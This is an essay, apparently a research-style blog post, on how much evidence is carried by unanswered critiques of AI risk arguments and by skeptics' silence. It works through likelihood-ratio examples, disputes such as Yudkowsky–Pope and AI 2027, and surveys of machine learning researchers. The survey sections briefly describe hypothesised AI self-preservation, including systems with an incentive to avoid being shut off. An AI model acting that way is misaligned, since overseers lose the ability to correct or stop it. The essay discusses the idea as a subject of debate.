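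The other study's results fitted the network less well. 185 participants judged whether an employee called Carl had done something wrong after a colleague, Keith, said nothing when asked about it. When Keith was Carl's friend, they responded as the network predicts. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the network predicts the strongest conclusions from his silence if he worked with Carl every day or was asked at an official enquiry, but participants drew stronger conclusions if he rarely saw Carl at work or was asked at a company party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants were thinking about loyalty between colleagues, but they haven't found a way to add loyalty to the network that produces these results.

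Loyalty may also explain why some critiques of AI risk arguments go unanswered. If a researcher thinks a critique of her friend's argument is right, she can't honestly defend him, and agreeing with the critic in public would embarrass him. She could defend him honestly if she thought the critique was wrong.

The largest difference between these politicians and the proponents of an AI risk argument is that the proponents may not have seen a critique published in a blog post. Suppose the biased expert in the example had only a 50% chance of noticing the question. She would then stay silent with probability 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.79 if it is false. The likelihood ratio against the claim drops from 2.1 to 1.2, so her silence lowers the claim's probability only from 50% to 45%.

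### How often authors answer criticism

Nobody seems to have counted how often proponents of AI risk reply to their critics, but medical researchers have counted replies in their own field. *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters* (Gøtzsche, Delamothe and colleagues, 2010) covers 350 research papers in the *BMJ* and the letters that readers posted online about them. Readers raised a substantive criticism of 105 papers, meaning a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. The authors replied in 47 of these cases, or 45%.

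Gøtzsche and colleagues found that authors were no more likely to reply when the criticism of their paper was serious. Two editors rated the severity of the criticism, and the average was 2.2 both for papers whose authors had replied and for papers whose authors hadn't. A reader therefore couldn't have judged how serious a criticism was from the authors' silence. This counts against the idea that authors answer minor criticisms and avoid serious ones. But a serious criticism can be wrong, and Gøtzsche and colleagues didn't report whether authors were less likely to reply when their critics were right.

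The reply rate seems to depend on where the criticism appears. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, found 58 published critiques of articles from 2018, most of them printed letters. Authors replied to 44, or 76%, and they answered letters more often than comments on a journal's website. Most criticism of AI risk appears on blogs and forums, which are more like website comments, so the lower *BMJ* figure is probably the better guide. Even that may be too high, because a journal's authors know their editors and colleagues read the journal.

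A reply isn't necessarily a good answer. In 41 of the 44 replies that Hardwicke and colleagues found, authors said that their article's core claims were unchanged, and only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. If nearly all authors who reply say that their claims still stand, their saying so is hardly evidence that the claims do. *COMPare* (2019), a study of researchers' responses to letters about misreported clinical trials, found that the researchers replied at length but often made inaccurate statements, attacked the critics personally or changed the subject. An argument may therefore be only slightly less likely to be right if its proponents leave a critique unanswered than if they reply.

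### Two silences compared

Suppose a little-known critic posts an objection on a blog. The proponent has a 70% chance of noticing it. If she does, she has a 60% chance of answering if the objection is wrong and a 30% chance if it is right. A reader has a 95% chance of finding her answer if she gives one. If the objection is wrong, the chance that the reader sees an answer is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 40%. If it is right, the chance is about 20%. The reader therefore has about an 80% chance of seeing no answer if the objection is right and 60% if it is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

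Now suppose a well-known critic puts a detailed objection directly to authors who usually reply. Their probability of staying silent might be 0.5 if the critique is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, a ratio of 5. If a reader thought each critique was 30% likely to be right, silence should raise her estimate to 36% in the first case and 68% in the second.

How strongly silence suggests that a critique is right depends on how often proponents answer critiques that are wrong. A rare silence from proponents who reply to almost everything is much more informative than silence from those who ignore nearly everyone. A proponent can therefore make her silence uninformative by never answering anybody. Readers then have no reason to count any particular silence as evidence against her argument, but they also lose replies that could have shown that an objection failed.

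The argument may also still be sound if the critique is correct, because the critique might concern a point the argument doesn't need. Suppose the reader thinks the argument is 50% likely to be sound if the critique is wrong and 20% likely if it is right. Before the reader considers any silence, the argument is 41% likely to be sound. The lack of a reply to the blogger's post lowers that to 39%, and the authors' unusual silence lowers it to 30%.

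### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the podcast Bankless that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, had heard people complain that optimists rarely engage with pessimists' specific arguments. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he answered the podcast claim by claim.

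For example, Yudkowsky had pictured the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the minds people are likely to build fill only a small part of that space. He argued that few learning processes work well, that the best ones operate on principles similar to the brain's, and that developers train them mostly on human text. He also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison between training and evolution, for much the same reasons Barnett and his co-founders later gave. Pope compared evolution's influence on human values to trying to land a plane at a particular airport only by choosing the shape of its fuselage before takeoff.

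Yudkowsky's reply began "This is kinda long." He asked which part was the strongest, so he could test it as a sample. He also found it strange that anyone would respond to an unscripted podcast instead of his written work, and suggested picking one item from his essay "A List of Lethalities". Pope said he had already done so. His post about an item on that list, written seven months earlier, had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the new post drew in a day. A reader who took the silence around the earlier post as a sign that proponents couldn't answer it would have ignored McGrew's first question.

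When asked for his strongest point, Pope named two. He was surest that Yudkowsky was wrong about whether current AI systems improve themselves, but he most wanted a response about evolution. Yudkowsky answered the first point. He said Pope had completely misunderstood his claim, which was only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope admitted that this reading hadn't occurred to him. He added the correction to his post and explained why he thought the corrected claim was wrong too.

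Yudkowsky didn't respond to the section on evolution in that 2023 exchange. He must have known about it, because Pope had just pointed him to it, and he presumably had something to say, because he had been making the evolution comparison for years. But he had offered in advance to look at only one part, and would probably have stopped there whether or not the rest was right, so his silence is almost no evidence either way. He and Soares used evolution again in their 2025 book, and the later arguments about the comparison are better evidence of whether it is sound.

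Some commenters on the post drew stronger conclusions. One, who had donated to Yudkowsky's institute, slightly lowered their probability of doom because his reply disappointed them. Another decided that people should ignore Yudkowsky's arguments, because he would never become more optimistic even if he had good reason to. If that were true, it would be a good reason to discount his judgments of his critics, but not to ignore arguments whose premises anyone can check.

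### The authors of AI 2027 and their critic

*AI 2027* is a scenario, written as a short story, in which AI develops very quickly. Its authors backed it with statistical models of when the most important advances would come. On 19 June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Among other things, it criticized the models' use of superexponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many fit into ten times the time taken by the first.

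Eli Lifland, who had worked on the models, checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He agreed with some of the criticisms and said he would make several changes. He had already released an updated model on 8 June, when titotal had written most of the piece. Titotal thought the update dealt with some of the objections but that most still applied. After publication, Lifland replied to most but not all of the points for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, and later linked to a fuller response. The authors defended publishing even a flawed model, partly because it allows people like titotal to criticise it.

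Silence from the AI 2027 forecasters would have been good evidence against their models, and a likelihood ratio of 5 would have been reasonable, because they had read titotal's critique, knew the models better than anyone and usually answered criticism. They did answer, so outsiders could see which criticisms they accepted and judge the rest. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that many of the remaining disagreements were about how closely a forecast's calculations should match past data, and that titotal went too far in several places. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a writer who had already looked through the code and distrusted the growth curve praised the critique. The writer hadn't noticed how strange the curve was or found several of the other problems.

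The dispute is about when powerful AI will arrive. Even if titotal is right on every point, the argument that such systems would be dangerous is mostly unaffected. The case is useful mainly because it shows that a critique can lead to changes in a model and narrow the disagreement when the authors respond.

### Answering some points and not others

Most replies leave something out, and sometimes the omission is more revealing than complete silence. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students whether a university should accept an applicant called James to study mathematics. Students who read a reference from his maths teacher saying only that he was punctual and did his best to look smart rated him lower than before, though both remarks were favourable. The same words from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. When the teacher had first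 praised James's mathematics, the remark about punctuality slightly raised his rating.

The students seem to have reasoned that a maths teacher would know whether James was good at maths and would have said so if he was. Similarly, if a proponent answers ten small points in a critique but skips the one that threatens her conclusion, readers know that she read the critique and had time to reply. The only usual innocent explanation left is that she thought the skipped point too weak to mention. Readers have another innocent explanation if she said in advance that she would answer only one point, as Yudkowsky did, or if she followed her partial reply with a longer one.

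### Do authors owe their critics an answer?

According to *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that authors have an obligation to respond to substantive criticism. If all authors met this obligation, silence would be strong evidence that an author had no answer. But the *BMJ* authors answered fewer than half of the substantive criticisms.

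LessWrong has no rule that people must answer critiques, and its users argued about whether it should have such a norm after Yudkowsky's reply to Pope. One was angry that Pope had engaged with the arguments and got a remark about length in return. People who worry about AI often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas, and this user asked why anyone would bother after seeing that response. Another replied that nobody should have to answer everyone, that Yudkowsky had already debated many critics, and that offering to answer one point was better than ignoring the post. A third said that Pope was really addressing the podcast's audience and so didn't need an answer from Yudkowsky.

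A general duty to reply would be unfair to authors, because raising objections takes less work than answering them. Milstead quotes an English clergyman, Henry Kett, who complained in the 1790s that a critic can fit a multitude of objections into a very small book, but nobody can answer them in the same space. A language model can now produce that many objections in minutes. If authors had to answer every objection, a critic could win by exhausting them, and readers who took each unanswered point as a concession would reward critics for raising more objections.

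Yudkowsky's request for the strongest point is a reasonable compromise. If a critic's best objection fails, the others are probably weaker, and the author has spent an hour instead of a week. But critics may not know which of their objections is best. Pope chose the one he felt surest of, and it turned out to rest on a misunderstanding, while other careful critics also pressed his objection about evolution. The method would work better if a third party chose the point, perhaps by a vote among readers.

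One commenter thought Yudkowsky should reply even though everyone could predict that he would disagree, because other people would benefit from seeing his reasons. This seems to be the best argument for a limited duty to reply. A proponent who asks the public to act on her argument is asking people who can't check all of it themselves to rely on it. She owes them an answer to the most serious objections, though not to every critic who raises one. She can meet that duty by linking to an existing answer, or a colleague can meet it for her.

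### Who is allowed to object?

Authors can also affect the record of criticism by deciding who may comment. LessWrong lets established authors ban particular users from commenting on their posts. A post about AI risk may therefore have no serious objections beneath it because nobody found a flaw, or because the person who found one was banned from commenting there.

Suppose five people read the post carefully. If it contains a flaw, one of them has a 40% chance of finding it and the other four have a 10% chance each. The probability that all five miss it is 0.6 × 0.9^4, or about 0.39. If nobody mentions a flaw, the likelihood ratio in favour of the post's argument is about 2.5, and a reader who began at 50% should move to 72%. If the author has banned the person with the 40% chance, the ratio is only about 1.5, and the reader should move to 60%. A reader who doesn't know about the ban will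 still move to 72% and be overconfident.

Banning a hostile user who drives away several good critics may raise the chance that somebody points out a flaw. A banned critic can still publish elsewhere on the site, where a reader who looks beyond the comments may find the objection. But some critics who see a ban may withhold their own objections, and nobody can count the comments they don't write.

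Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, criticises the usual account of what we can infer when people don't object, because it describes an ideal conversation and leaves out the circumstances of systematically marginalised people. Her point also applies to a junior researcher whose next grant depends on a proponent's approval. Such a researcher may be free to comment in principle but still have good reason not to.

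Journals can have the same effect as bans. *COMPare* sent letters about misreported trials to five leading medical journals, and two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected all the initial letters they received. The trial researchers therefore had nothing in print to answer, and readers of either journal would have seen neither a criticism nor a refusal to reply. A reader should likewise find out who was able to object to an AI risk argument, and look for objections in places its author doesn't control, before taking a lack of objections as a sign of its strength.

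## What does it show when skeptics ignore an argument?

Most people who doubt AI risk arguments are free to publish objections and never do. Proponents may conclude that these skeptics have no objection worth publishing, but a skeptic could stay silent for any of these reasons:

1. She has never met the argument.
2. She has met it and thinks it obviously wrong.
3. She would gain nothing by replying.
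4. She fears that a reply would draw attention to the argument and make it look respectable.
5. She has looked for a flaw and failed to find one.

Only the fifth explanation directly favours the argument. The second is some evidence against it if the skeptic is a good judge, and the others are hardly evidence either way. An outside observer cannot tell which of the five explains her silence.

Skeptics who try to refute an argument and fail may also be the hardest to notice, because some of them stop being skeptics. Armstrong's example of a critic in 2013 was Holden Karnofsky, who later changed his mind. A proponent who counts only current critics will miss people like him, even though someone who tried to criticise an argument and came to accept it is better evidence for it than someone who never replied.

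### When being ignored helps and when it hurts

Suppose a reader thinks an argument is 50% likely to be sound. She then learns that the experts in the field have ignored it, publishing neither criticism nor support.

In some fields, experts enjoy exposing mistakes. If they published responses to 60% of flawed arguments and only 20% of sound ones, they would ignore 40% of flawed arguments and 80% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so being ignored would raise an argument's chance of being sound from 50% to 67%.

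In other fields, experts don't bother to refute bad arguments. Physicists don't usually search each new design for a perpetual motion machine to find the flaw. Suppose such experts would ignore a flawed argument 90% of the time but a sound one only 40% of the time. A sound one would worry them, so somebody would be more likely to defend it, build on it or try to refute it. The likelihood ratio is now 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and being ignored lowers the argument's chance of being sound from 50% to 31%.

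If the reader can't tell which kind of field she is dealing with and thinks the two equally likely, a sound argument has a 0.60 probability of being ignored and a flawed one has a 0.65 probability. Learning that the argument was ignored therefore lowers her estimate that it is sound only from 50% to 48%.

Experts who ignore an argument neither refute it nor support it. In the second field, the reader's estimate falls because of the missing support, not the missing refutation.

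### "We have no good critics"

In a LessWrong thread about Garfinkel's 2018 talk, one proponent wrote, "We have no good critics." The commenter knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously invested in doing so. To the commenter, machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun seemed to find the arguments so obviously wrong that they weren't worth any time beyond saying so. Someone replied that proponents might have overemphasised the story of a single system rapidly improving itself, leading some outsiders to dismiss the whole field because they thought this was its only argument.

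If the first commenter was right about Ng and LeCun, they had the second reason for silence, and perhaps the third, so their silence was not evidence that they had tried and failed to refute the arguments.

Another participant asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics becomes substantial evidence for a position. Somebody answered that it depends on how many people know the claim and care about it. Nobody has a good criticism of "2 + 2 = 4", and people rely on it constantly, so somebody would probably have noticed if it were wrong. If few people know or care about a claim, there may be good objections that nobody has noticed or bothered to write up.

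This answer is right but incomplete, because what silence shows also depends on what people do when they notice a flaw. Physicists know about perpetual motion and care whether it is possible, but they still don't respond to most new designs for perpetual motion machines.

The number of good critics also depends on who qualifies. A machine learning engineer with a doctorate in semiconductors, who doubted that research on AI risk was worth its cost, offered to help the first commenter. Another participant replied, without judging his case, that a serious critic should expect counter-criticism and still have something at stake two years later. A critic who met this standard would be useful in a long debate, but it would exclude someone who published one decisive refutation and never returned. A participant who sometimes wrote skeptical pieces complained that it was hard to get any counter-criticism,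 which gives skeptics one less reason to write.

Skeptics may also see little point in writing a long reply. One essayist looked for a work arguing that superintelligence poses only ordinary risks, in as much depth as the main works on the other side, and couldn't find one. He wasn't very surprised, because few people would think of writing a serious book to explain that a catastrophe isn't coming.

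### "I would have heard about it by now"

A reader who knows of no refutation may think that if the argument had a serious flaw, she would have heard about it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studies inferences of this form, and one of them is the title of his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, gives the example of a parent who knows at breakfast that Madonna is still alive, because a daughter who avidly follows her on Twitter looks perfectly fine. He also quotes five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for a belief of this kind to be knowledge. Applied to refutations, they are:

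1. Source existence: some people in the reader's community are disposed to report flaws in arguments like this one.
2. Reliable coverage: those people reliably find such flaws and publish them.
3. Sufficient interval: they have had enough time to do it.
4. Silence: the reader hasn't come across a refutation.
5. Receptivity: she would come across one if they published it.

The parent's belief about Madonna easily meets all five conditions, but a belief that nobody could refute a particular AI risk argument usually meets only the fourth. In 2018 hardly anybody was writing detailed criticism, so there were few sources from which to hear a refutation. Coverage is still unreliable if readers of AI risk arguments miss flaws as often as medical reviewers miss planted errors. The mistaken claim about coherence theorems lasted sixteen years, so an argument from last spring hasn't had enough time to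 be refuted. A reader who follows only proponents may never see a refutation that skeptics consider decisive.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) show in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that if a reader has good coverage, lacking enough evidence to justify believing a claim gives her enough evidence to justify disbelieving it. If her coverage is poor, the absence gives her only the modest likelihood ratio that the detection probability allows. Palermos emphasises that she also has to set her expectations at the right level. Someone who learns about AI from television should be much less confident of hearing about a technical refutation than someone who reads the specialist forums.

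Skeptics can turn the same inference against the argument. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, argues that laypeople may dismiss an objection to expert opinion even if they never see experts answer it. They need to be justified in believing that experts would have addressed the objection if it were worth addressing, that a good enough objection would have changed the experts' minds, and that the news would have reached them. If most AI experts think it is reasonably safe to keep building more capable systems, an AI risk argument is an objection to their opinion. A layperson could then reason that a good argument would already have changed the experts' minds.

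Levy limits this inference to broad questions of public interest. He wouldn't let a layperson use it to dismiss a video claiming that a Bronze Age volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, because newspapers might not report a change in expert opinion about the date. By the same standard, a skeptic can't use it against a single technical premise about how training shapes a machine's goals. She might use it on the broad question of whether AI endangers humanity, but many leading scientists have publicly sided with the proponents on that, so she can't say that the experts considered the danger and were not persuaded.

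Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, observes that relying on coverage justifies people in dismissing surprising claims with little discussion. This saves experts a lot of time when they are right, but it leaves no record of their reasons, so nobody can check whether they found a flaw or never looked. Levy concedes that a person who dismisses a good objection to bad science may be unable to tell that she differs from someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science.

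### How well do AI researchers know the arguments?

Levy's first condition holds only if the experts have considered the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning, out of 1,090 invited by email. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew several ideas, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

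| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: keeping control of systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
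| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here, because it is the usual reason for thinking that a machine with almost any goal would try to gain power. If most of these experts had at most heard of the term, they could hardly have been looking for a flaw in that argument. They may still have known the idea under another description, since 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Field also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, in which case true familiarity is lower.

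Suppose a proponent says that none of 100 randomly chosen AI researchers has refuted her argument. On Field's figures, about 21 of them know instrumental convergence at least fairly well. If a fifth of those have studied the whole argument, only about four people have really looked for a flaw. Suppose that, if there is a flaw, each of them has a 10% to 15% chance of finding it and being able to persuade competent readers of it, and a 50% chance of writing it up. The likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is then 1.2 to 1.4, which raises a probability of 50% to between 55% and 58%. If all 100 had searched independently, with a 10% chance of success and the same 50% chance of writing it up, the ratio would be almost 170.

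Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. The survey gives this some support, since 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms, so the worry may come before the familiarity. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme, which could account for part of the pattern. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with that concept explains about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

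Field also gave each participant one short reading: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that avoided existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to show that the readings had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a well-chosen text might have raised concern more. But five minutes is too short to learn a literature, and only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey.

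Longer conversations seem to have had more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 92 came from lists of submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, and Gates chose the other five on informal recommendations. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked them for their views on two arguments:

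- Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous.
- Such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, which is also dangerous.

The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Some of those who disagreed expected ordinary development to solve the problem, or testing to catch failures before release. Others said that designers wouldn't choose an objective that created such incentives, or that people would be watching. Proponents have answers to all of these objections, and some of the answers may be good. But an outsider looking only at published criticism would have seen nothing from most of these people and might have thought they had no objection.

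Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure may be too high, because they were describing their own beliefs to researchers interested in changing them. Still, many had not settled their views in advance. Of 30 who said at some point that humanity wouldn't develop advanced AI, nine also estimated during the conversation when it might arrive.

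The interviews also suggest why so few researchers look into the arguments on their own. People who didn't want to work on alignment told Gates that they had other priorities or skills, or that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Many assumed somebody else was handling it. These are versions of the third reason for silence, and they would apply whether or not the arguments were sound.

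### More reason to reply

By 2026 skeptics had more reason to answer AI risk arguments than in 2018. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An engineer who thought the idea silly could no longer assume that only a few enthusiasts believed it. The argument also threatened some people's work by then. When Field asked what was most problematic about the readings, one respondent complained that the United States was following Europe's "incredibly stupid behavior" in restricting AI development. Barnett and his co-founders had a similar motive for their 2025 critique.

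Skeptics now have more reason to answer the general case for AI risk, so their silence about it is stronger evidence than it used to be. However, those with a commercial reason to reply may be satisfied with a reply that only sounds good. Silence about a new technical argument has gained much less weight if newspapers and legislators haven't noticed the argument.

Publicity has also made some things more awkward to say. Field describes a debate that has begun to turn tribal, with people calling one another "doomer" and "accelerationist". Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that when people have social incentives not to share evidence against a claim, it is more likely that such evidence exists but the rest of us haven't seen it. A researcher at a safety organisation may hesitate to publish an objection that her colleagues' opponents would gladly quote, and an engineer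 at a company that sells AI may hesitate to say that she found the argument convincing. Evidence both for and against the argument is therefore probably scarcer in public than in private.

### Experts who remain unconvinced

Armstrong conceded that experts' failure to accept an argument is evidence against it, but he thought this was a small worry. It is a larger worry if the experts have studied the argument, because a sound argument should persuade more of the people who study it than a flawed one would.

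People had much the same disagreement about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. One commenter in an online discussion said that if a whole book by the leading experts on a position contains no convincing evidence, that is evidence against the position. A defender of the book answered that unconvincing evidence is no reason to disbelieve a claim. He gave the example of someone before telescopes who said that the planets are worlds with moons, and who would have been right but unable to produce good evidence. He made an exception for claims that, if true, should have good evidence. If the book had claimed that the danger was obvious, he said, the lack of consensus would have been a strong reason to doubt it.

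The defender asked what the update would look like in probabilities. Suppose the book's authors had a 30% chance of writing a convincing book if its thesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. An unconvincing book then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, so a reader who began at 50% should drop to 44%. If good evidence would have been equally unlikely either way, as before telescopes existed, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%. So the other commenter was right that an unconvincing book can count against its thesis, and the defender was right that the effect may be very small.

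A sound argument may also take a long time to persuade people. An expert who thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance and then reads an argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise her estimate to about 9%. She will still tell a surveyor that she doesn't expect a catastrophe, even though the argument was strong and she responded to it correctly. The book's defender similarly said that nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading one book.

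This reply weakens over time. Suppose that each year of serious study gives a sound argument a 20% chance of persuading an expert and a flawed one a 10% chance. If the expert is unpersuaded after one year, a reader who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should drop only to 47%. After ten years, the reader's confidence should be 24%. But only years of study count, and most of the experts in Field's survey had apparently not begun studying.

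Calling the experts unconvinced is also inaccurate. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These people reject some of the stronger claims about AI risk but accept a modest one, so whether they count as unconvinced depends on which argument someone is defending.

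The result also depends on which experts one asks. People in industry averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Industry researchers may be protecting their work, and safety researchers may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Neither group is expert in every premise. A machine learning engineer may be able to judge whether training produces machines with goals of their own, but she has no special knowledge of whether such a machine could defeat a government. Her doubt is most informative when she can say which premise she rejects, and many of the people Gates interviewed could do that as soon as they were asked.
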